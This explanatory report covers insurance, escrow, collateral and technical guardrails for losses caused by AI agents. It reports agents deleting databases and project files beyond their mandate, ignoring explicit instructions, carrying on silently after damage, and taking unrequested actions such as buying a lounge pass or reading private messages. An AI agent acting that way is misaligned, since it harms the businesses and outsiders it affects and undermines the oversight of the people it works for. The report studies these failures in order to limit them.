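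They also expect the agents themselves to respond to liability, since paying damages would leave an agent with less money for the computing power it needs. The agent would only have to act as if it wanted to keep its resources, without feeling fear or regret. There isn't much evidence that today's agents would do this reliably. Hadfield and Koh note research questioning whether language models have stable preferences. Claudius, for example, gave away a tungsten cube even though it could keep notes on its shop's balance.

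*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares agents to ships, whose owners are often far away and hard to sue. Maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can then hold it in port and sell it. The comparison is most useful for an agent that pays its own server costs and keeps running after its owner is gone, since there may be no one else to sue. But a ship is valuable and has to dock somewhere, whereas an agent's software may be a copy of something anyone can download, so a court would need to find a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet it could seize.

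*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes giving agents their own cryptocurrency wallets and letting them use their reputation as collateral. An agent that failed to repay a loan would lose its good record and find it harder to get work. That might reassure a lender, but it provides no money to pay an injured outsider's hospital bill.

Blycha and colleagues would instead register agents as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified person or company. A victim would then know whom to pursue, and recovery would not be limited to the agent's separate budget. But if the registered owner were a company with $50,000, the victim would be no better off than with an A-corp.

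### When text leads to ruinous claims

A chatbot can also bankrupt a company if it harms enough people. Suppose a provider has 50 million users, and one in 100,000 has a valid claim for $1 million because of something the chatbot told them. The provider owes $500 million plus legal fees.

A defendant can owe more than it owns over words alone. Free Speech Systems, the American broadcaster Alex Jones's company, filed for bankruptcy in July 2022 while families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School were suing over his claims that the shooting was a hoax. Courts later awarded the families more than $1 billion. Jones had repeated the falsehoods for years, so his case is a poor guide to what a court would award for a chatbot's accidental error.

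Claims over a chatbot's text usually take months or years to reach judgment, which gives the provider time to correct the chatbot, settle cases and raise money. The provider may still become balance-sheet insolvent before paying any damages, because a court assessing its finances can count pending claims at their likely value. But it can probably keep paying its staff in the meantime.

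## Insurance, escrow and collateral for agent errors

A company can arrange in advance for money to cover its agent's mistakes. Insurance replaces a large, uncertain loss with a regular premium. In escrow, a third party holds a payment until someone has checked the work. Collateral is money or property that one side pledges and forfeits if it causes a loss. The speed of payment matters almost as much as the amount for the hypothetical retailer, because it could fail over a loss it can afford if the money comes back too late.

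First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, and liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others. The $3.96 million in overpaid refunds is a first-party loss, while the flooded tenants have a liability claim. A business can be well insured for one kind of loss and have no cover for the other.

### Why ordinary policies fit badly

Insurers designed cyber insurance mainly for attacks rather than for agents' mistakes. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most policies are written for a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server. An agent can lose a company money without any such event, by using access the company deliberately gave it. The retailer's agent used the retailer's own credentials, so there was no intruder to trigger the policy.

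Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla, says some agent losses "will absolutely fall within cyber policies". He expects more difficulty where there is no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Some cyber policies also cover accidental outages, usually under the heading "system failure". This cover might have paid PocketOS for income it lost while its database was missing. It would not reimburse the retailer, because the retailer's own systems kept working.

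Professional liability insurance pays when a client claims that a negligent service cost them money. The provider's policy might therefore pay if the retailer sued the provider. The retailer's own policy would not help, because the retailer is not its own client.

| Policy | Normally covers | Overpaid refunds | Flooded tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Break-ins, ransomware, some outages | Probably not | Usually not |
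| Professional liability | Clients' claims over a negligent service | Only through the provider's policy | Usually not |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | Probably not, as nobody set out to steal | No |
| General liability | Others' claims for injury, property damage or defamation | No | Yes, unless the policy excludes AI |

### Silent cover and express cover

Many policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. Insurers call this silent cover, as opposed to express (or "affirmative") cover, which names the risk. *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cites an industry report that found that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies not designed for autonomous systems.

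When a policy is silent, the policyholder may benefit, because courts in many countries read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. But disputes can take years to resolve. After the NotPetya malware hit the drug company Merck in 2017, it claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. A New Jersey appeals court rejected the insurers' argument that the attack was an act of war in 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024. The retailer, with no cash and a payroll to meet, could not wait six years to be paid, even if it had a good argument.

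After NotPetya, the Lloyd's of London insurance market told its members to state clearly whether each policy covered cyber losses. Insurers are now doing the same for AI, with some confirming cover and others removing it.

### Exclusions in general liability policies

Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising out of generative AI. A narrower one removes only cover for "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. The third applies to liability for a company's products and finished work.

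It is unclear whether these exclusions apply to agents. Verisk's definition of generative AI covers systems that learn from data and can create content or responses, such as text or code. The retailer's sprinkler agent opened a valve, but it did so with a tool call, which is text that a generative model wrote. US courts also often read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer would have a good argument for refusing to pay for the flood. The retailer would still have cover if an old-fashioned timer had opened the same valve.

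The exclusions make no difference to the overpaid refunds, which general liability policies did not cover anyway. They mostly affect outsiders such as the tenants, who could still sue but could collect only from the retailer's own assets. Similarly, an exclusion for defamation matters much more to someone suing a small company over its chatbot than to someone suing Google.

### New wording at Beazley, QBE and MSIG

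Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how existing policy wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. It lists MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their policies.

QBE says its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". This helps a company whose attacker uses AI, but an agent that pays the wrong amount causes no conventional cyber incident. MSIG's head of cyber for North America, Ryan Kratz, said only that insurers would need to keep reviewing their policy wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

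Beazley has published the most detail. On 17 September 2026 it confirmed express AI cover in its cyber policies and professional policies for technology companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026) describes a "clarifying endorsement", an amendment that expressly addresses AI-related events within existing cover. Rosanes (2026) points out in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* that the endorsement addresses attackers' use of AI but leaves questions open about the client's own use.

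About a week later, Beazley partly filled that gap. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) reports that its new provisions deal with allegations that a company's use of AI broke regulations, and with earnings lost when a company has to shut down an AI system. The retailer might therefore recover sales it lost while its refund agent was shut down, but that is a very different loss from the $3.96 million the agent had paid out.

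Some insurers are also discussing targeted exclusions, and Claims Journal describes two that would seriously affect the retailer. One concerns losses that a single model or platform causes at many organisations at once. The other concerns an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may class as a non-cyber event.

### Specialist cover

A few companies, including Armilla, Munich Re (through aiSure) and AXA XL, sell insurance specifically for AI, covering risks such as underperforming models, false outputs and copyright infringement. Armilla has advertised limits of up to $25 million per organisation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that also certifies agents, has advertised up to $50 million. Either limit would be ample for the retailer, but even the higher one would cover only about an eighth of the losses if a provider's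 faulty update cost 100 retailers $396 million.

The retailer would need to check how a policy defines a loss. A policy against underperformance typically pays when a model's results fall below an agreed standard, which suits an agent whose error rate rises gradually from 1 percent to 3 percent. The agent processed only 667 of the month's 40,000 refunds on its worst night, so its monthly error rate would still have been under 3 percent. A policy that counted errors but ignored their size might pay little or nothing.

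### Pricing an agent from its records

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but agents have produced very few. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using records of agents' actions instead. Their basic unit is the "customer-task-trace episode", which combines one customer, one job and a log (the trace) of the agent's tool calls and messages during that job. They reject a single price per model because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow.

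The method works as follows.

1. Software sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
2. It scores the action on irreversibility (α), the amount it could affect (β), uncertainty (γ), timing within the job (δ) and how clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent (ε).
3. It calculates the action's risk as r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε). The weights w₁ to w₄ depend on the type of work, and σ converts β to a number between 0 and 1.
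4. It combines the scores for the whole trace, giving 60 percent of the weight to the average action and 40 percent to the average of the riskiest fifth. Many safe actions therefore can't hide one dangerous one.
5. It converts the result into a probability of a claim, then multiplies by the amount the policy would pay, given the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit.

Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so an action that changes nothing scores zero even if it is uncertain and touches thousands of files.

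| Action | α |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0 |
| Writing to a file that keeps earlier versions | 0.10 |
| Deleting something restorable | 0.70 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Completing a payment | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1.00 |

The order of the scores is sensible, but the gaps between them are debatable. Before PocketOS's loss, Railway let customers undo a deletion made through its website but not the kind the agent made. On this scale, the agent's deletion is only 43 percent riskier than one that could be undone, which seems far too small a difference. The score of zero for reading also seems too low, because a company may have to investigate and notify people even if an agent only reads personal data it shouldn't.

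### A $12,324 premium

The premium has one part for the expected loss and another for the tail loss:

P = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR95

CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. The number θ covers the insurer's costs and profit, and λ reflects the cost of keeping enough capital to survive a bad result.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that repairs how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and updating the database, which the agent did without a trial run, scores 0.621. The formula gives a 22.1 percent chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and CVaR95 is about $18,327. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium is 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50, or $12,324.

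Hardly anyone would pay that to insure a $29,200 job. The same paper assumes that a software company can have a person review an episode for about $80, so the example supports checking the update more than insuring it. The result is also quite sensitive to the method. The fourth step calls for the riskiest fifth of the actions, which would be two out of ten, but the calculation uses only the riskiest one. Averaging those two lowers the estimated chance of failure to about 13 percent, which is below the 15 percent threshold at which the system would have stopped the agent.

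### What the tests found

The first test of trace-based pricing used 25,000 simulated episodes covering four types of customer and four types of task. A flat price per product missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for trace-based pricing. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial users underpaid by up to $55,000. In a real market, the low-risk customers would probably leave, which would raise the price for everyone else.

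They then used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks. Accurate premiums did not reduce the tail loss, since a premium only changes who pays. When the system intervened before actions whose expected cost exceeded the cost of a review, it did so in 18.8 percent of episodes, and CVaR95 fell by 72 percent, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool did so in 25.7 percent of episodes and left CVaR95 at about $5,000.

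An expert reviewed the labels on 300 traces and accepted 295 unchanged. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the expert could see the existing labels, and people tend to agree with answers they are shown. The expert rated the reasoning behind the loss as fully sound in only 53.7 percent of cases and at least partly sound in the rest. The expert also checked only whether the labels made sense, not whether the dollar amounts were right.

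The $569 result is weak evidence about real pricing. The simulation assigned each episode a hidden probability of failure and generated the trace from that probability, with some noise, so a method that reads traces was bound to do well. Its estimates ranked the episodes in nearly the same order as the hidden probabilities did (a rank correlation of 0.948). On 5,000 real coding traces, however, the risk score ranked a failed job above a successful one only about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

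Synthetic data also can't show how often real agents fail, what the failures cost or whether customers behave differently once they have insurance. Even for the real traces, the researchers used rules to assign dollar amounts, so the 72 percent reduction is in modelled losses. Only 41 of the 1,000 traces fell into the financial category, where demand for insurance may be strongest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say their results can be used to compare policies but not to set final prices.

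They also limit the method to agents with a defined role. An insurer needs many comparable traces to price a job from its trace, and the more things the agent can do, the more traces it needs. A refund agent produces 40,000 similar jobs a month. A general-purpose assistant with a web browser may never do the same job twice, and the researchers consider it uninsurable by this method.

### When every copy fails at once

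If an insurer covers only the retailer's once-in-a-century night, the expected loss is $39,600 a year. The average loss in the worst 5 percent of years is $792,000, because one in five of those years has a $3.96 million loss. With the same θ and λ as before, the premium is about $279,000 a year, or seven times the expected loss.

An insurer with many clients could normally charge much less, since few of them would have their bad night in the same year. This is the basic principle of insurance, and it fails when every client uses the same agent. Xu and colleagues show why with a simple model. In any period there is a probability q of a shared fault, such as a bad update. The average claim per client is μ₁ if the fault occurs and μ₀ if it doesn't. As the number of clients grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

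q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The number of clients does not appear in this formula, so the insurer can't reduce the variance below that level by adding clients. If the clients' losses were independent, the variance would shrink towards zero as the insurer added more.

For the retailers, q is 0.01, μ₁ is $3.96 million and μ₀ is zero. The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which measures how much the average claim typically differs from the expected $39,600.

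| Retailers insured | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $394,000 | $394,000 |
| 100 | $39,400 | $394,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,940 | $394,000 |

An insurer with 100 of these retailers and $20 million to pay claims would expect $3.96 million in claims a year, whether the retailers' faults are independent or shared. If the faults are independent, the insurer runs out of money only when six or more retailers claim in the same year, which happens about once in 1,900 years. If the retailers share a fault, it owes $396 million about once a century and can pay 5 cents on the dollar. An insurer that looked only at expected claims would miss this difference, and the retailers would not discover it until they tried to claim.

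Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same point to the Financial Times in 2025. He thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Ordinary software has already come close to causing losses on that scale. After the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024, Delta Air Lines, one of the companies affected, put its loss at $500 million, a figure CrowdStrike disputes.

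An insurer can limit how much it pays for any one shared fault, buy reinsurance, or insure clients that use different models. It can also exclude shared faults altogether, but that leaves the retailer without cover for the event most likely to ruin it, at a time when the provider may well be insolvent too.

Raising premiums only partly solves the problem. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, premiums covered claims and costs in 23.8 percent of runs with λ at 0.3 and in 79.8 percent with λ at 1, where premiums were higher. But at those higher premiums, only about half of the simulated deployments were still worth insuring without extra controls. The simulated insurer had no capital or reinsurance, so a real one should do better.

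### Escrow and collateral on a $10 exchange

Insurance normally covers a business for a year. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose covering a single job. Their Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for who holds the money at each stage of a job and who gets it if the agent fails. (The first author is Wenyue Hua. Cheng Hua leads the separate work on verifiable agent insurance.)

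In their example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's AI assistant offers a fee of 50 cents, payable on success. The agent that will do the exchange asks for $2. Both sides sign an agreement that fixes the task, the deadline and the test for success.
2. The assistant puts the $2 fee in escrow.
3. An underwriter, the party taking on the risk, assesses the job. It asks Andy for a premium of 20 cents and the agent's provider for $1 of collateral.
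4. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks up the $1. If the provider refuses, Andy can cancel or go ahead without cover.
5. The assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve the release of the $10.
6. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt as evidence.
7. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange succeeded, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can file a claim, which the underwriter pays up to the agreed limit.

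If the agent loses the whole $10, the provider's collateral covers $1 and the underwriter, which collected 20 cents, pays the other $9. The underwriter loses money if such losses happen in more than about 2.2 percent of jobs. Andy pays $2.20 to exchange $10, which is not a sensible purchase, so the example only illustrates the procedure.

The premium and collateral apply only when the user hands over money or financial authority before anyone can check the result. For a report or a set of slides, the standard uses escrow alone, on the theory that the user risks only the fee. This works reasonably well for a chatbot's output if the user checks it before acting on it. The standard puts tax returns in the same group, but escrow works less well for them because refunding the fee doesn't cover a penalty, and the paper itself mentions elsewhere that a mistake can bring penalties and audits.

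### Does the underwriter survive?

Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. In the first test, the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged a premium equal to the job's expected loss plus a margin.

| Margin | Jobs whose users chose cover | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 44.6 percent | 61 percent | −$1,412 |
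| 100 percent | 12.6 percent | 24 percent | Positive |

The underwriter became insolvent with no margin, but finished $3,419 ahead with a 10 percent margin. The paper concludes that the underwriter needs a margin. This is surely right, but the run without a margin is weak evidence for it. A premium equal to the expected loss should break even on average, so a small deficit could be bad luck.

More worryingly, an underwriter that failed to identify any of the risky jobs charged so little that 82 percent of users chose cover, and it finished $67,483 in debt. An insurer for agents may therefore be popular because it has underestimated the risk, and its customers would find out only when it stopped paying claims.

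Xu and colleagues argue that premiums in the style of the Agentic Risk Standard are too low because they include nothing for the tail loss. For the database update, such a premium would be about $3,732, below the expected loss of $6,453. That comparison is fair only if the provider's collateral doesn't absorb part of the loss. The broader criticism holds, however, because the 5,000 simulated jobs fail independently, so the simulation doesn't include a fault that hits all of them together.

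It also assumes that everyone learns the true outcome of each job. In practice an evaluator has to decide, so the arrangement depends on that evaluator being honest and competent. Suppose 2 percent of $10 exchanges fail, which costs the underwriter an average of 18 cents per job. If the evaluator also wrongly fails 1 percent of the successful exchanges, the average rises to about 27 cents, more than the 20-cent premium. If the evaluator wrongly passes failures instead, Andy loses his $10 and the provider keeps its fee. An evaluator whom providers choose and pay would have an obvious incentive to pass failed jobs.

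An evaluator can easily check a currency exchange against a bank receipt, but would find it much harder to judge whether an agent had negotiated a contract well. The parties might then end up in the kind of dispute that escrow is supposed to avoid.

### Verifiable agent insurance

Cheng Hua and colleagues address the evidence problem in their October 2026 proposal. A provider promises that its agent will follow certain rules that software can check, such as never deleting anything without permission or never emailing anyone outside an approved list. The provider places a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money under fixed conditions.

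While the agent works, software records each tool call and sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record so far. Altering the record later would change its fingerprint. A user who believes the agent broke a promise files a claim and posts a bond. The provider has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. If the record is missing or doesn't match the fingerprint, the user wins automatically. If the verifier finds no violation, the provider keeps the user's bond.

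This would suit a case like PocketOS's, and the customer would not have to rely on the provider's goodwill or on a log the provider could edit.

The researchers tested the system on 709 runs in which an agent broke a rule. It caught 63.6 percent of them, and 79.8 percent when the agents recorded details such as the user's permission in a form that software can read. It also raised false alarms in about 7 percent of the runs without a violation. One test of deliberate attacks, in which the system caught more than 90 percent, raised the averages considerably. In simulated airline and shop customer service, the test closest to the retailer's refund agent, it caught 16 to 19 percent, and 58 to 63 percent when the agents recorded those details. Recording costs less than a cent per session in blockchain fees.

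Despite its name, the scheme is closer to a security deposit than to insurance. No insurer pools the risk of many providers, and the payout is a fixed sum that may differ greatly from the user's loss. In the paper's example, a deposit of 1 ether covers ten payouts of 0.1 ether. An eleventh user has to wait for the provider to add money, which an insolvent provider will not do. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and empty the deposit before real users claim.

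Neither scheme compensates outsiders unless someone has named them in advance. The flooded tenants did not sign an agreement or take part in a session with the agent, so they would still have to sue.

### Should cover be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory insurance is that it protects people like the tenants from companies too poor to pay. It could also make those companies more careful. In Shavell's example, the company with $3 million skips a $60,000 precaution that would cut the yearly chance of $10 million of harm from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If the company had to insure against the full $10 million, its insurer would expect to pay $100,000 a year without the precaution and $20,000 with it. If the premium reflected that difference, spending $60,000 on the precaution would save the company $80,000 in premiums.

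Insurance can encourage a company to take precautions only if the insurer can tell whether the company took them. Otherwise, the insurer has to charge everyone the same, and the company has even less reason to be careful because someone else now pays for the harm. Shavell made both points about compulsory insurance in general. The trace records that Xu and colleagues use might help, since they would let an insurer see whether an agent rehearsed a risky step or asked for approval.

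Most countries already require insurance for cars, which also injure strangers and often belong to people who couldn't pay a large judgment. But car insurers have decades of claims data, while insurers of AI agents have almost none. A law that required cover before insurers could price it might in effect let them decide who may use agents, and small firms would probably suffer most. It would also require businesses to buy AI liability cover just as some insurers are removing it from their policies.

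Nuclear power may be a closer comparison, because insurers had very little claims history and losses could be enormous. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator must buy a large private policy. If an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute to a shared pool, and the law caps their total liability. In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed a similar system of limited strict liability and compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced AI models. A shared pool would suit a fault in a widely used model, which no single insurer could cover, but it is harder to justify for a shop's refund agent. A cap also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it.

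A government could instead require companies to set aside collateral. Victims would not have to argue about insurance exclusions, and they would not lose the money if an insurer became insolvent. But collateral is expensive. If capital costs 5 percent a year, locking up $10 million costs $500,000 a year to guard against an expected $20,000 of harm, and few small companies have $10 million to lock up.

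Any requirement to hold insurance, escrow or collateral would need a minimum amount, and legislators often set such minimums too low. The taxi owner in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* had the insurance that New York required, which is why the injured pedestrian tried to reach his other assets. A single minimum for all AI agents would make little sense, because an agent that controls a building's sprinklers can do far more harm than one that can refund $60. Basing the amount on the harm an agent could do to outsiders would be fairer, though someone would have to check that companies had not expanded their agents' powers without disclosing it.

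Compulsory liability insurance would also cover only what the law makes a company pay, so the café across the road from the flood would still get nothing.

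## Guardrails that limit what an agent's error can cost

A guardrail is a technical or procedural limit that prevents a mistake, stops it early or caps its cost, whereas insurance and collateral help pay for an agent's mistake after it has happened. Chatbots need guardrails mainly to make false statements rarer, but agents also need guardrails that cap the loss, because some of their mistakes will take effect before anyone sees them.

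### Guardrails for text

A company can ground its chatbot's answers in documents by using software that searches its policies for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. This might have saved Air Canada C$812.02, since the correct bereavement policy was on a page its chatbot linked to. But someone has to keep the documents up to date, and a model can still misread them, as Google's apparently did in the Munich case.

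A filter is a second program that checks each answer before the user sees it. A filter that blocked accusations of crime against named people would probably have stopped ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Walters, but it would also block true answers about people with convictions. Disclaimers can make readers less likely to rely on an answer, but they don't make it more accurate.

These measures make a loss less likely but do not limit its size. If grounding halved the 400 mistakes that the hypothetical retailer's refund agent makes in an ordinary month, the retailer would save $12,000. But grounding would not have prevented the confusion of cents with dollars on the worst night.

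FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) makes a similar distinction for the US stockbrokers it oversees. For all generative AI, it suggests monitoring prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and having people check for errors. For agents, it adds controls on what the system can access and do. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) concludes that a broker's duties change materially once its AI can take action. That goes further than FINRA, which lists the controls as things firms may wish to consider.

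### Narrow permissions

The simplest guardrail for an agent is to give it only the access its job requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but it doesn't need to change prices or delete customer records. Abdelwahab describes four levels of access to Railway's systems, the broadest of which covers everything in a customer's account. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database.

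Companies can also keep agents away from live data. Jason Lemkin's agent would have deleted only test records if it had used the separate databases that Replit's *Development and production* now describes.

Narrow permissions take work to maintain. A sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of a computer, is safe but needs configuring for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People may also remove restrictions that get in their way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who turned off delete protection so an agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

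### Spending limits outside the model

A few lines of ordinary code between the model and the payment company can refuse every refund above $200, whatever the model writes. Instructing the model never to refund more than $200 is less reliable, because it might not follow the instruction. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them. In 56 of the reports, the model had failed to follow explicit instructions. In 28 of those, the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from, because the software had shortened a long session. Public reports can't show how often this happens, but they show why a limit should not depend on an instruction staying in that text.

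The retailer normally refunds $2.4 million a month, or about $3,300 an hour. During the 12-hour fault, the agent tries to pay out about $333,000 an hour. Suppose the retailer's software blocks any refund that would bring total refunds over the past 60 minutes above $10,000.

| Limits in place | Most the agent can pay out during the fault |
|---|---|
| None | $4 million |
| $10,000 an hour | $120,000 |
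| $10,000 an hour, with an alarm that gets the agent stopped within an hour | $10,000 |
| $200 per refund | Nothing, because every inflated refund is $6,000 |

The $4 million includes the $60 that the retailer owed each customer, so the loss is $3.96 million. With the hourly ceiling alone, the agent would pay about $72,000, because only one $6,000 refund fits under the ceiling each hour.

A loss of $120,000 would not threaten a retailer with $1 million in cash. The provider's liability cap is also $120,000, so the retailer could in principle recover the full loss. If 100 retailers each limited their losses to this amount, one faulty update would cost them at most $12 million in total instead of $396 million.

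Both limits would sometimes block legitimate refunds. A customer returning a $2,000 sofa would have to wait for an employee. If the retailer made nearly all its refunds during ten hours of the day, they would average $8,000 an hour in that time, and a busy afternoon could reach the ceiling. The retailer might need a higher ceiling during the day than at night.

Slower faults can also stay within the limits. Suppose the agent triples every refund, paying $180 instead of $60. Each refund is below the $200 limit, and the total is exactly the $10,000 allowed per hour if refunds are evenly spread. The retailer loses about $6,700 an hour, which would use up its cash in just over six days and its net assets in 19. Normal refunds total $80,000 a day, and adding a daily limit of $100,000 would make the cash last 15 days. A rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid would stop most of these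 refunds immediately.

The general rule is:

loss ≤ R × T + H

R is the most the agent can pay out per hour, T is the number of hours until someone notices the fault and stops it, and H is harm that payout limits don't cover. If several agents have separate ceilings, R is their sum. For an agent that deletes records or emails private data to the wrong person, H may be nearly the whole loss. The sprinkler agent spends nothing, so it needs a physical limit, such as the $4,000 safety device.

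A $500 limit per transfer would also have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away 52 million tokens, if the software had a current price for the token.

### Delays, undo and backups

A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it becomes final. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered deletions through its API in April 2026, PocketOS could have restored its database itself. The retailer could hold each refund for 24 hours, and staff who discovered the fault the next morning could cancel all 667. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, and the delay would help only if someone checked the queue.

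Developers have also built ways to reverse an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool calls, describes two. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans a job, then runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS records the steps an agent takes so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. *POLAR* objects that people can audit these reversals only afterwards. Payments pose a more basic problem, because the compensating action for a mistaken refund is to ask the customer to return the money.

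Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what the command did and undo it if necessary. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents mistook the damage for part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time both with and without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less often with it.

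Eleven tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, but the need for something like YoloFS is clear. Files were permanently lost in 40 percent of the reports of actual or demonstrated harm where it was known whether they could be recovered. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of the cases where its reaction was known. YoloFS can't take back a secret that an agent has already read, so it asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

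Backups are the last resort, and they have to be out of the agent's reach. The agent could reach the ones PocketOS relied on, but a copy stored with another company, under a password the agent did not have, would have survived. The main costs are storage and regular tests that the copy works. With daily backups, a company can still lose up to a day of bookings, compared with the three months PocketOS lost.

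### Duplicate payments

Suppose the agent sends a $60 refund and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If it tries again, the customer may receive $120. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not go through, or if the system receiving it can handle repeats safely.

Software developers usually solve this by giving each payment an identifier. The retailer's software could attach the customer's return number to every attempt, and the payment company would pay only once per number. This costs little, but the software has to create the identifier once and reuse it. Otherwise the payment company would treat the second attempt as a new refund.

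Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause the same problem, because the agent may lose its record of a payment that has already gone through. ACRFence, one of the systems the paper surveys, keeps a separate log of irreversible actions and checks it when an agent is restored.

Of the incidents described earlier, Knight Capital's came closest to being a simple duplicate, because its software kept trading after it had filled customers' orders. Comparing each new trade with the original order would have stopped the extra trades.

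### Human approval

Asking a person to approve everything wastes attention on harmless actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common alternative, which sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. Software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The retailer could refuse refunds above the purchase price, automatically pay others of up to $200 and have an employee check the rest. If 2 percent of refunds need checking, reviewing those 800 a month for five minutes each would take about 67 hours. Reviewing every refund for one minute would take about 670 hours.

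Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence that people approve too many of an AI agent's requests. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

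Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and developers at work might be more careful than the testers, who had no projects of their own to lose. Still, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because they pay more attention when they can see the whole job. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The automated check misses 11 percent of dangerous commands and doesn't cap the loss when one gets through.

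People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

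| How people gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6 percent | 18 |
| Approved only what an automated reviewer sent them | 53.9 percent | 10 |
| Set rules in advance for each type of action | 39.6 percent | 10.9 |

Rules set in advance did worst because people rarely made a firm decision. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, though some may have been glad of the lounge pass. The rules did significantly worse than approving every action, but their difference from the automated reviewer was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The automated reviewer also sent all seven unrequested actions to a person, so the study did not test how well software blocks such actions by itself.

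People in this experiment saw few requests, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, while the testers in Anthropic's study had to spot a single dangerous command among many routine ones. This suggests that human approval works best when requests are rare and easy to understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that requests should show whether an action can be undone, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust.

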